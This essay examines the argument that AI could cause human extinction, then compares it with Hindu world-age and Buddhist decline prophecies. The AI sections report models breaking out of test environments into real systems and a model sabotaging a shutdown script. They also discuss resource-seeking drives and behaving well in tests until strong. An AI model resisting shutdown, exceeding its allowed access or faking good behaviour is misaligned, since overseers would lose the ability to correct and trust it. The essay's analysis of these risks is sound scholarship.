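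Good's conclusion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose one unit of improvement lets a machine find *k* more units. If *k* is a half, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and never add up to more than 2. If *k* is greater than 1, each round of improvement is bigger than the last. Yudkowsky opened a 2013 paper with Good's paragraph and treated the size of these returns as an open problem.

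Good originally said that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would mean no one could stop the machines from taking over.

### Subgoals that suit almost any aim

Butler, Turing and Good did not explain why a machine would seek power. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, offered a reason in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes it with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot will play no chess if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, but that some people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

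The same reasoning covers other subgoals. In an article on Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro argues that a chess robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for books and tutors, and that it could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. He expected the same of companies and political groups with simple goals. He also said that the drives arise unless designers explicitly counteract them, which people who retell the argument tend to leave out. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) is a typical academic dismissal. The argument is strongest for a machine with only one goal, and few people would deliberately build a chess robot like that.

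Nick Bostrom, who had earlier listed AI among the extinction risks, joined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, even one as silly as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, the system would have reasons to preserve itself, keep that goal unchanged and acquire resources. People could die without the machine hating them, because, as Quillette (2024) summarises the book, a superintelligence might decide that we waste resources and let us die through neglect. Bostrom also pointed out that a system too weak to resist correction has a reason to behave well until it is strong, so good behaviour in tests would prove less than it seems to.

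In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that training could give AI the wrong goals. They say that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the system ends up with whatever inner tendencies happened to produce it. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply none. They call for a treaty to stop work that could lead to superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared, as a last resort, to bomb data centres.

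Turing and Wiener cited Butler, Bostrom cited Omohundro, and Yudkowsky cited Good. Nobody has traced a similar chain of citations from apocalyptic religion. Religion may still have influenced these writers, but anyone who claims the argument came from Revelation would need to show which of these steps came from there.

### Four premises and the evidence for them

In its present form, the argument has four premises:

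1. AI systems will exceed human ability at most of the tasks that give people power, including research on AI.
2. Their goals may not be the ones their makers intended.
3. Capable systems will tend to resist correction and gather resources, whatever their goals.
4. The defences people put up may fail.

If all four are true, people could lose control of their future. Extinction would also require the systems to do something, on purpose or through neglect, that kills everyone.

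Tests of what AI can do, especially on work that nobody has done before, bear on the first premise. On the day Coxon resigned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The breakthrough was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. But the computer scientist Cal Newport says of superintelligences that "we have no idea how to create such machines." He says the companies' answer, that the models will work it out for themselves, recycles a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s.

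Newport is right that the idea is old, but mathematicians had also failed for decades to settle the Navier–Stokes problem before AI agents did. A better reason for caution is that people can check a proof quickly, whereas engineers have to train a new AI system to find out whether its design works. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objects that nobody can define superintelligence properly because there are many kinds of intelligence. But the premise doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence, because it requires only systems that beat people at particular things such as hacking, persuasion and research.

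To assess the second premise, researchers need to know what trained systems do in situations their instructions don't cover. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that nobody had asked the models to do this, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Executives at both companies reply that more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences are worse when they don't. Both statements can be true. The breakouts happened during tests of hacking ability, so the systems may have been following instructions too literally, as in Wiener's factory, with no hidden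 aim.

The third premise is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can give a system a task and then try to stop it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated and found that the models complied every time once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. They attributed the resistance to confusion about which order to follow.

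Omohundro's argument does not require a wish to survive, so a system that blocks its own shutdown to finish some sums is behaving as he predicted. Clear instructions removed the behaviour, which fits his qualification that it can be counteracted, but the experiment does not show whether instructions would still be enough for a much more capable system. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

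The fourth premise concerns people as much as machines, so the evidence includes both how well monitoring and containment work and how companies and governments behave under pressure. The testing environments failed in the summer of 2026, but the companies announced the breakouts and paused some tests. Security experts who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

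Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that recent scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People who expect a disaster organise, pass laws and refuse to use the technology, and each of these can change the outcome. Jedlička is criticising scenarios of slow decline, but the point also applies to faster ones if people have enough warning. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Opposition has begun, but so far it has not stopped the race.

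### The argument in September 2026

Coxon's posts touched on nearly the whole argument. He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). But much of his complaint concerned the fourth premise. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Good described this trap in 1998. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate given the pressure on it.

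Little of this was new, but the audience had changed. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which got 6.1 million. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the Democrats' ally Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in views to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres that spring. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether the warning is true.

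People most often repeated Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers had found a typical estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question specified losing control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Some people also use "doom" to mean outcomes other than extinction. The numbers therefore show how worried informed people are, but add little to the evidence for the premises. Giving each of the four premises a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, produces a chance of about 13 per cent that all four are true.

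Critics asked, as Andreessen had in 2023, who would profit from regulation. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, argues that regulation would keep out new competitors that could not afford to comply. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from present harm, such as software that directs every movement of a warehouse worker. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. That answers the charge against him, but not the charge against companies that warn of disaster while preparing to sell shares.

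Ball objects more to journalists' deference than to anyone's motives. He says they hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball is right about part of the argument. Engineers know more than most people about what their systems can do and how badly training controls them, but they have no special knowledge of how governments or the public will respond, which is half of the fourth premise. His wider charge, that the AI industry imposed the story, fits the story's present prominence better than its origin. Butler was a sheep farmer, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote, and Omohundro was heckled for his argument.

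### What would survive translation

Someone who had never heard of the Bible could follow the bottle factory case, and could test whether a machine interferes with its own off switch. People may reject one of the four premises for reasons from their own philosophy, as the Chinese philosophers Song mentions do when they doubt that machine intelligence will exceed ours. But they have to understand a premise to reject it, and their disagreement is then about machines.

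Three features of the usual story are more dramatic than its premises require. The most conspicuous is the decisive moment when a machine crosses some threshold and humanity loses. Good's intelligence explosion is a technical reason to expect such a moment, but only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a "gradual disempowerment" that has no such moment. AI replaces people as workers, then as makers of culture and as officials, until institutions no longer serve human interests. Jedlička doubts that people would let this happen, but the scenario shows that the danger does not depend on a final battle.

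The claim that everyone would die is harder to classify. Skeptic quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "all biological life on Earth" to die along with us. He argues that a system seeking ever more resources would eventually seek the ones that keep us alive. Butler accepted that machines would rule, but he thought people would be comfortable pets. To conclude that losing control means extinction, one has to assume that the system's goals leave no room for people, and nobody has observed a superintelligence's goals. In making this assumption, people could most easily rely on a familiar picture of the end instead of evidence.

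The hope that an obedient superintelligence will cure diseases and end poverty is not part of the case for danger. Wiener made his case without it, and warned that people could not justify the assumption that "the faster we rush ahead" with new powers the better. The hope matters to the argument because it is one of the reasons companies give for building superintelligence. It is also the part of the story that most resembles the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil, and many of the people who believe in it most strongly want AI development to go faster.

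## World ages and cyclical time in Hindu tradition

The *Mahabharata* counts against the absence claim, that Asian traditions have nothing like the Western end of the world. This Sanskrit epic, which reached its present form around the middle of the first millennium CE, contains prophecies of a last age in which nobody lives past sixteen, and of seven suns that will burn the Earth before a flood covers what remains. Hindu tradition does hold that the world then starts again, but that leaves open how long people have to wait for the end, and whether anyone has ever expected it soon.

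### Four ages and a day of Brahma

In Hindu tradition the world passes through four ages, or yugas: Krita (or Satya), Treta, Dvapara and Kali, the present age. The ages are named after throws in an ancient dice game, in which kali is the losing throw. In the Mahābhārata, the sage Markandeya explains the ages to King Yudhishthira by comparing morality to a bull, which stands on four legs in the Krita age and loses a leg in each age that follows. Brodbeck (2024) points out in *Temporal Transitions and the Character of the Earth in the Mahābhārata* that human lifespan shrinks in the same proportion, from four hundred years to one hundred.

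Each age is also shorter than the one before. Later writers multiplied the epic's figures by 360 because they took its years to be years of the gods, in which one day and night lasts a human year.

| Age | Legs of the bull | Human lifespan | Length in the epic | Length in later texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krita | 4 | 400 years | 4,800 years | 1,728,000 years |
| Treta | 3 | 300 years | 3,600 years | 1,296,000 years |
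| Dvapara | 2 | 200 years | 2,400 years | 864,000 years |
| Kali | 1 | 100 years | 1,200 years | 432,000 years |
| Full cycle | | | 12,000 years | 4,320,000 years |

A thousand full cycles make one day of Brahma, the creator god. By the longer figures, that day lasts 4.32 billion years, and a night of the same length follows. Brahma lives for a hundred years of 360 such days and nights, about 311 trillion human years, and then he too dissolves.

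By the usual reckoning, the Kali Yuga began on 18 February 3102 BCE (Johannes Bronkhorst, in Fleming, Knudsen and colleagues' *Science and Society in the Sanskrit World*, 2023). Indian astronomers probably arrived at this date by calculating backwards to a time when the planets stood close together. By 2026, 5,127 of the age's 432,000 years had passed, just over 1 per cent, leaving 426,873. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so on this reckoning people will go on living in the Kali Yuga for longer than they have existed so far. Anyone who takes the numbers literally has no reason to expect the age to end this century.

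### How an age ends

Markandeya's account of the Kali age is a long complaint about how people will behave. In Ganguly's translation, *Mahabharata Vana Parva*, he predicts that sons will kill their fathers, people will cut down trees and gardens without regret, and travellers who can find no food or shelter will lie down by the road. Much of his distress is about rank. Servants will explain the scriptures while priests wait on them, and girls will choose their own husbands. People will also worship bones inside walls, which is probably a jibe at Buddhists, who built monuments over relics. The account reflects the view of Brahmins, the priestly class, who feared losing their position.

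The *Vishnu Purana*, a sacred history centred on the god Vishnu, takes up the same theme. Taylor (2021), in *The Viṣṇu Purāṇa*, guesses that it reached its current length in the fourth or fifth century CE. According to Wisdom Library's *The Vishnu Purana (abridged)*, people of the Kali age will be old at twelve and dead by twenty, flee to the mountains to escape their kings' taxes, and spend their money on houses and none on guests. Readers in almost any century could apply to their own time the prediction that "property alone will confer rank", which appears in an outline of the text on Ancient Voice.

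Then Vishnu comes down to Earth as a Brahmin called Kalki. In the epic, weapons and warriors appear as soon as he thinks of them, and he kills robbers and foreigners wherever they hide. After his victory, in SriPedia's *Mahabharata, Book 3*, he gives the Earth to the Brahmins at a horse sacrifice and retires to a forest. In the popular version he rides a white horse and carries a fiery sword. Revelation has a similar rider, and some scholars have suspected Iranian influence on both figures, though the resemblance alone can't show whether they are right.

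The epic also has a gentler ending without a saviour. Brodbeck explains that people in this version become so miserable that they change their ways, and as they become better they live longer. Some people survive in both endings. In the *Vishnu Purana*, the minds of those still alive at the end of the Kali age become as clear as crystal, and these people are the seed of a new humanity.

### How a world ends

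At the end of a day of Brahma, nobody is left on Earth except Markandeya. In Ganguly's translation, a drought of many years comes first, and thousands of people and animals starve. Seven suns dry up the rivers and seas. A fire then burns everything on the Earth and in the regions below it, until twelve years of rain put it out. Markandeya, who cannot die, wanders alone over the water until he sees a boy sitting in a banyan tree. The boy swallows him, and inside the boy's body Markandeya finds the whole world still going on, with its cities, rivers and farmers at work. The boy is Vishnu, who keeps everything safe until Brahma wakes and makes the world again.

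In Émile Torres's terms, this is extinction in the weak sense, since people vanish from the Earth for 4.32 billion years and then return. The Stoics and other Greeks had a similar idea. Jews, Christians and Muslims expect God to end history once and to judge everyone who has ever lived. Hindu tradition has no need of a last judgement because people are continually rewarded and punished through karma, the principle that their deeds determine their later births. Ankur Barua writes in *Hinduism*, a 2025 entry in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, that a Christian has one life in which to get it right and a Hindu has many.

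Neither pattern includes permanent human extinction. The last book of the *Vishnu Purana*, which Philaletheians' *The End of Our World Is Not Nigh* outlines, describes three kinds of dissolution: one at the end of Brahma's day, one that dissolves even the elements, and a person's final release from rebirth. Only the release is permanent. It is the nearest thing to extinction in Hindu tradition, and wise people are supposed to want it.

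### When Brahmins thought the end was near

The long figures came later. The Vedas, the oldest Sanskrit scriptures, contain nothing about world cycles. Bronkhorst thinks that Brahmins borrowed the idea from the eastern Ganges plain, where Buddhists and Jains already believed in it. One of his clues is the number 84, whose multiples appear throughout Buddhist and Jain descriptions of the universe but never in the Vedas. The first multiple of cosmic importance in a Brahmin text is the height of Mount Meru, the centre of the world, which the *Mahabharata* gives as 84,000 yojanas (a yojana is several miles).

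After the Maurya Empire collapsed around 185 BCE, Greeks and then Shakas, a people from Central Asia, invaded northern India. The Brahmin who wrote the *Yuga Purana*, probably in the late first century BCE, took the invasions as signs that the age was ending and expected a golden age to begin soon. Bronkhorst follows Vincent Eltschinger, a scholar of Indian Buddhism, who argues that the oldest prophecies of this kind described a golden age and a cataclysm, and that the orderly scheme of four ages came later. By about the fourth century, under the Gupta emperors, Brahmins had less to fear. Someone then multiplied the lengths of the ages by 360, which put the end, in Bronkhorst's phrase, "at a safe distance".

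Brodbeck adds that early audiences of the epic would also have expected the new age soon. The Kali age was supposed to have started with the great war the epic describes and to last 1,200 years. The poem is now older than that, yet people do not live to four hundred, as they were supposed to in the new age. The theory is therefore false on its original figures, and multiplying them kept it from being disproved.

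Luis González-Reimann has argued since 2002 that the yugas were not part of the *Mahabharata*'s original story, and that later commentators, followed by modern scholars, read the finished doctrine back into it. Jarow (2022), in *The Mahåbhårata and the Yugas*, calls his arguments solid. Bailey, in *The Mahabharata and the Yugas*, objects to the assumption that the Kali Yuga gives the story a "gloomy" background, and thinks the epic depicts a more specific problem, a time when people reverse their proper roles. González-Reimann's later article, summarised in *The Kali Yuga in Context* (2015), dates the idea of the Kali Yuga to about the first century CE, when it helped explain the disasters that had befallen the Vedic order.

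The dates matter for the claim that Hindu tradition lacks apocalyptic expectation. Within about a century and a half of each other, a Brahmin under foreign kings and Jews and Christians under Rome all concluded that the present order was about to end and a better one would begin. The Brahmin reached this view before the Book of Revelation was written, so he could not have taken it from there.

### Shorter cycles and new Kalkis

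Even after the recalculation, people still brought the golden age forward. The epic contains a second theory, in which the age depends on how good the king is. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Sanskrit law book, compares a sleeping king to the Kali age and an active one to the golden age. Arvind Sharma, a professor of comparative religion, notes that many ancient kings had flattering inscriptions carved to announce that the golden age had begun with them.

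Some modern writers have revised the traditional lengths and dates of the ages. The Bengali yogi Sri Yukteswar argued in *The Holy Science* (1894) that a full cycle takes only 24,000 years and that the Kali age had ended around 1700. Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist, put its end in 1899. The Hare Krishna movement keeps the traditional figures but expects a golden age within the Kali age, a belief that Broo's *Bhaktivedānta Swami and the Golden Age* traces to the modern faith in progress of the movement's founder. Some Europeans on the far right adopted the doctrine's pessimistic half. The Marginalia Review's *The Alt-Right Apocalypse* describes how Julius Evola, an Italian philosopher, and Savitri Devi, a French-Greek convert to Hinduism, used it to predict the collapse of the modern West. Savitri Devi also cast Hitler as a forerunner of Kalki. In these cases Western expectations of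 the end drew partly on Indian prophecy, although people usually assume the borrowing went the other way.

Several people have claimed to be Kalki, or their followers have claimed it for them. According to Bahai Library Online, Bahá'ís identify Kalki with their founder, Bahá'u'lláh, and believe the Kali Yuga is ending now. In south India, Vijay Kumar became known as Kalki Bhagavan and told his many followers that a golden age would start in 2012.

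The Brahma Kumaris, a worldwide movement whose leaders are mostly women, teach an especially urgent version of the doctrine. Lekhraj Kirpalani, a jeweller from Sindh in what is now Pakistan, founded the movement in the 1930s after visions of a terrible war and of the paradise that would follow. His followers teach that the cycle lasts 5,000 years, 1,250 for each age. They therefore believe that the Kali age is almost over and that we already live in a short period between the old world and the new. They expect nuclear war, civil war and natural disasters to destroy the old world. Those who have purified themselves through meditation and celibacy will then, they believe, be the first to be born in the golden age, which begins with 900,000 people in India.

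Many members expected the destruction in 1976. According to the sociologist John Walliss, the movement later offered the public less prophecy and more meditation and self-improvement, but kept its teaching about the end. This group is an exception to Barua's generalisation that India has no equivalent of the Christian elect, the chosen few who suffer in the old world and bring in the new one.

Kirpalani may have absorbed some of the urgency from Christian missionaries, who had been preaching in India for generations when the Brahma Kumaris began under British rule. But the sequence of a corrupt age, a catastrophe and a golden age was already in Hindu scripture for him to use, and the missionaries could not have influenced the *Yuga Purana*, which is much older.

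### Oppenheimer and the destroyer of worlds

The most famous Hindu line about the end of the world comes from the Bhagavad Gita: "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." Most people know it through Robert Oppenheimer, who quoted it in a 1965 television documentary while recalling the first atomic test. He had read the Gita in Sanskrit in the 1930s with Arthur Ryder, a professor at Berkeley.

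The line is verse 32 of the eleventh chapter of the Gita, which is part of the *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna has lost the will to fight because his cousins and teachers are in the enemy army. His charioteer Krishna, who is Vishnu in human form, reveals himself as a vast being with flaming mouths, into which the warriors rush like moths. When Arjuna asks who he is, Krishna answers with the line that Oppenheimer quoted. In the Sanskrit he calls himself *kala*, which usually means time but can also mean death, as Ryder translated it. *Loka*, the word for "worlds", can also mean people. Krishna then says that the warriors facing Arjuna will die whether or not he fights, and in the next verse he tells Arjuna to be merely the instrument.

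In context, the verse is about the men on one battlefield, and Krishna's purpose is to persuade Arjuna to do his duty. The historian James Hijiya argued in 2000 that Oppenheimer valued the Gita for this lesson, because it suggested that a scientist should do his own job and leave the use of the weapon to statesmen. Brodbeck explains that the gods arranged the war because the Earth had complained that the weight of so many people was crushing her. More than a billion men die, humanity survives, and the next age, the Kali Yuga, begins.

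Oppenheimer's quotation from the Bhagavad Gita is popularly understood as a scientist's horror at having made the end of the world possible. That meaning comes from the bomb and his television appearance, so the quotation is poor evidence that Hindus foresaw human extinction. But he did find words to match the explosion in a Hindu text, which counts against the view that only the Bible could have supplied them.

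### Circles and lines

The absence claim often rests on a larger one, that Asians think of time as a circle and Westerners as a line. The Romanian historian of religions Mircea Eliade gave this larger claim its best-known form in *The Myth of the Eternal Return* (1949). He argued that people in most ancient societies protected themselves from what he called the terror of history by treating events as repetitions of what the gods did in the beginning. He thought the Hebrews were the first to value events that happen only once, as acts of God, and that Christians followed them. He put India on the cyclical side. He also saw that the yugas could be a comfort, because people who know they live in the Kali age expect to suffer and can make sense of their suffering.

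In *Cyclic and Linear Time in Early India* (2002), the historian Romila Thapar calls this picture of India "the received wisdom of the past 200 years". Early European scholars searched Sanskrit literature for histories like their own and recognised only one, Kalhana's twelfth-century chronicle of Kashmir. They ignored other regional chronicles and decided that people who saw time as cyclical could have no sense of history. Thapar suggests that this conclusion suited them because it left India's history for Europeans to discover. In *Time as a Metaphor of History* (1996), she argues that Indians used cyclical time for the universe and linear time for human affairs, which they recorded in genealogies, biographies, the years of a king's reign and dated eras.

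For example, a court poet dated an inscription on a temple at Aihole in southern India both to year 556 of the Shaka era, which is 634 CE, and to 3,735 years after the *Mahabharata* war. The poet used the start of the Kali age as a fixed point from which to count forwards, as Christians use the birth of Christ. According to Carvalho's *Tempo, Mito, História e Metáfora*, a review of Thapar's book, Thapar also notes that linear ideas can appear inside a cyclical scheme, as with the saviour who comes at the end of the age, and that the Greeks wrote history despite having a cyclical cosmology.

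The philosopher Anindita Balslev argues in *A Study of Time in Indian Philosophy* (1983) and later essays that the phrase "cyclical time" confuses time with what happens in time. If time were literally a circle, this moment would come back, and each of us with it. Indian philosophers disagreed about what time is. Some considered it a single eternal substance, while Buddhists recognised only momentary events. But the cycles they described are of worlds, which follow one another as days do. Barua argues that no world is a copy of the last, because people who have attained liberation never come back. The Stoics believed in exact repetition, and the Brahma Kumaris still do, but the classical Hindu schools did not.

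China fits the contrast even less well. In his 1964 lecture *Time and Eastern Man*, Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, described many Chinese cycles. The Chinese count years in cycles of sixty, and the eleventh-century philosopher Shao Yong held that each world lasts 129,600 years. But officials of one dynasty compiled the history of the previous one, and Chinese astronomers expected to know more than their predecessors. Needham concluded that linear time was dominant in China, and that the Chinese were more like Jews and Christians in this than like Indians and Greeks. He accepted the old view of India, which Thapar and Balslev later attacked.

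Eliade's contrast describes a real difference between scriptures, since the *Vishnu Purana* has many worlds and the Bible has one. But we can learn much less from it about how people in India or China thought about their own century, and it would be a poor basis for guessing what people there think about AI.

### One lifetime in a cycle

The size of the cycle weakens the contrast further. If the 4.32 million years were a single day, the Kali Yuga would take up the last 2.4 hours, we would be less than two minutes into it, and a life of eighty years would last 1.6 seconds. The next golden age is about 17,000 generations away, and human conduct only gets worse until then. Someone living inside the cycle therefore sees the same decline as someone who believes that time runs in a straight line and things are getting worse. In *How Religion And Science Both Predict The End Of The World*, on indi.ca,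 the Sri Lankan writer Indrajit Samarajiva says that whether the world ends once or many times "is immaterial when you're in the middle of it". He illustrates the difference in mood by imagining a Hindu who asks "First time?" of a monotheist beside him on the gallows.

Samarajiva is right about the experience, but more is lost in a catastrophe if humanity never returns. Carl Sagan estimated that extinction would prevent 500 trillion future people from living. If humanity always returns, those people, or others like them, are only delayed, and a believer in rebirth may expect to be among them. According to the *Vishnu Purana*, a day and night of devotion in the present age, the worst one, earns as much merit as ten years did in the golden age. On that view, the sensible response to a bad age is to worship, and there is less reason to try to change its course.

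Hindus who feel calm about extinction could have good grounds for it in the long figures for the world ages, by which humanity has another 426,873 years however badly people behave. Belief in cyclical time does not give this assurance on its own. The Brahma Kumaris believe in a stricter cycle than almost anyone, and they expect most people now alive to die when it next turns.

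## Buddhist prophecies of decline, destruction and renewal

The seven suns that burn the Earth in the *Mahabharata* also appear in a sermon from one of the oldest collections of the Buddha's teaching. In Bhikkhu Sujato's translation, part of *The Great Chapter*, the ocean shrinks under the extra suns until it is ankle deep, then lies in scattered puddles like rain in cows' hoofprints, until there is too little water to wet the tip of a toe. The whole Earth smokes under the sixth sun, and the seventh sets it alight and leaves no ash.

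In *The Sermon of the Seven Suns* (1900), the translator Albert Edmunds printed New Testament verses above the text, including the prophecy in 2 Peter that the Earth will burn up. The world ends by fire in both texts, but Peter's day of the Lord comes "as a thief", while the Buddha's sixth sun appears "after a very long period". The Buddha also draws a different lesson from the fire, telling the monks in the Chinese version (translated in Dharma Pearls' *Seven Suns*) that everything made of parts is unreliable and that they should stop clinging to it. The fire in the sermon is not a punishment, and nobody can prevent it.

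The seven suns leave no human being on Earth, so in scale the sermon comes as close to a warning of human extinction as the Hindu dissolution does, and closer than a prophecy that ends only a religion or a social order. But Buddhists did not think the people were lost. In the fifth-century account by the commentator Buddhaghosa, gods warn everyone 100,000 years ahead, and people improve their conduct and are reborn in heavens that the flames don't reach. A new world later forms, and beings come down to live in it. The prophecy was also too distant to make Buddhists act at the time, since none of them had any reason to expect an extra sun in his own lifetime.

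### A week of swords

The Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta, the "Discourse of the Lion's Roar of a Wheel-Turning Monarch", contains a darker prophecy in which people are to blame. Bretfeld (2025), in *The Dīgha Nikāya*, dates it between the fifth and first centuries BCE. A wheel-turning monarch is a king who rules the whole world justly. After seven such kings, an eighth governs by his own ideas and gives nothing to the poor. A man steals because he has nothing to live on. The king gives him property, other people hear of it and steal too, and the king starts beheading thieves. The thieves then arm themselves and behead their victims.

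From then on, each new vice shortens people's lives. They had lived for 80,000 years, but the children of the killers live for 40,000. After lying, slander, adultery and greed have spread, people live for about a hundred. The Buddha then predicts a time when people will live for ten years and girls will marry at five. Butter, sugar and salt will have disappeared, and nobody will have a word for "moral". For seven days people will mistake one another for wild animals and kill one another with swords that appear in their hands.

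A few will hide in forests and on mountains, living on roots and fruit. When the week is over they will come out, rejoice to find one another alive, and agree to stop killing. Their children will live for twenty years, their grandchildren for forty, and so on, as each generation behaves better than the last, until people live for 80,000 years again.

Bretfeld calls the massacre the "near extinction of humankind" and attributes it to political failure. It therefore resembles modern warnings more than the prophecy of the seven suns does, because better government could have stopped the decline at the start. He also notes that the recovery happens without Buddhism. The old teaching has vanished by then and the new one has not arrived, so the survivors work out for themselves that they should not kill. Unlike in the AI extinction narrative, some people survive, and the Buddha knows in advance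 that they will.

The slaughter is also far off, since it comes when the human lifespan has fallen to ten years. By a rule that became standard in East Asia, the lifespan was a hundred years in the Buddha's day and falls by one year each century, so it reaches ten about nine thousand years after him.

Maitreya, the future Buddha (Metteyya in the sermon's Pali), arrives only at the end of the recovery, in a rich and crowded world. He rescues nobody from the massacre and doesn't judge the people who committed it. *Maitreya Vyakaranam*, a later scripture about him, also sets his arrival in a rich and crowded world. Anālayo (2014) notes in *Maitreya and the Wheel-turning King* that the sermon also survives in two Chinese versions. One of them does not mention Maitreya, so an editor may have added him to the Pali text.

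East Asian Buddhists commonly place the coming of Maitreya, the future Buddha, 5.67 billion years away. This figure appears to be a mistake, because he is said to be waiting in a heaven where a life lasts 4,000 years and each day equals 400 of our years, which gives 576 million years (4,000 × 360 × 400). Even that is more than a hundred times the length of a full Hindu cycle of four ages. The doctrine still gave rebels in China a saviour and a perfect world to promise, and they announced many times that he had already come.

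### How long the teaching would last

Buddhists worried most about a smaller and much nearer end, in which the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching, would disappear from the world. According to the rules for monks, the Buddha said that the Dharma would have lasted a thousand years, but would last only five hundred because he had let women join the order. In *The Dharma-ending Age*, Tan (2010), citing the historian of Buddhism Jan Nattier, lists seven reasons that early scriptures give for the decline, all of them faults of Buddhists themselves. They include admitting women, lack of respect and lack of diligence.

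When Buddhist teaching outlasted the five hundred years predicted for it, Buddhists found new scriptures or new readings that gave it longer, from one thousand to five thousand years. Brahmins similarly lengthened the Hindu ages.

One of the most influential prophecies describes how the Dharma will end. Three foreign kings invade India and persecute Buddhists, and a king from Kaushambi, on the Ganges plain, defeats them. To atone for the bloodshed, he invites every monk in the land to a feast. The monks quarrel over who keeps the rules properly, somebody kills the last enlightened man among them, and by morning they are all dead. The foreigners are probably Greeks, Shakas and Parthians, so the prophecy draws partly on the same invasions that the *Yuga Purana* describes with alarm. But the Dharma ends because of the monks' quarrel, not the invasions. In introducing a Tibetan version, Nattier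 suggests that the prophecy was addressed to monks who had grown rich and complacent.

In Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, the accepted lifespan of the Buddha's teaching became five thousand years. *Anāgatavaṃsa (Deśanā)* (Bretfeld, 2025) introduces a later chronicle of the future in which the teaching disappears in five stages. First nobody can reach enlightenment, then nobody keeps the rules, and then the scriptures are lost volume by volume. A pious king sends an elephant round the city with a thousand coins in a golden casket for anyone who can recite four lines of the Buddha's words, but nobody can. Next, monks cut their robes down to a scrap of yellow cloth, take up farming and trade, and eventually throw away the scrap. Finally, the Buddha's relics gather under the tree where he was enlightened and form his likeness. They preach once more, to an audience of gods with no humans present,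 and then burn.

When the teaching vanishes, there are still plenty of people with farms and families, but they don't care about it. Bretfeld points out that later Buddhists joined this story to the one in which human lifespans shrink to ten years, so that the teaching vanishes just as civilisation reaches its lowest point. The two stories had separate origins, and he considers the timing a coincidence. In 1956, believers in Burma, Ceylon and India held great festivities to mark the halfway point to the teaching's disappearance. They probably would not have celebrated a countdown to their own deaths.

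### Three ages in China

Chinese Buddhists divided the decline into three ages. In the first, the True Dharma, people have the teaching, practise it and reach enlightenment. In the second, the Semblance Dharma, they have the teaching and practise it but no longer reach enlightenment. In the third, the final age of the Dharma (Chinese *mofa*, Japanese *mappō*), only the teaching is left.

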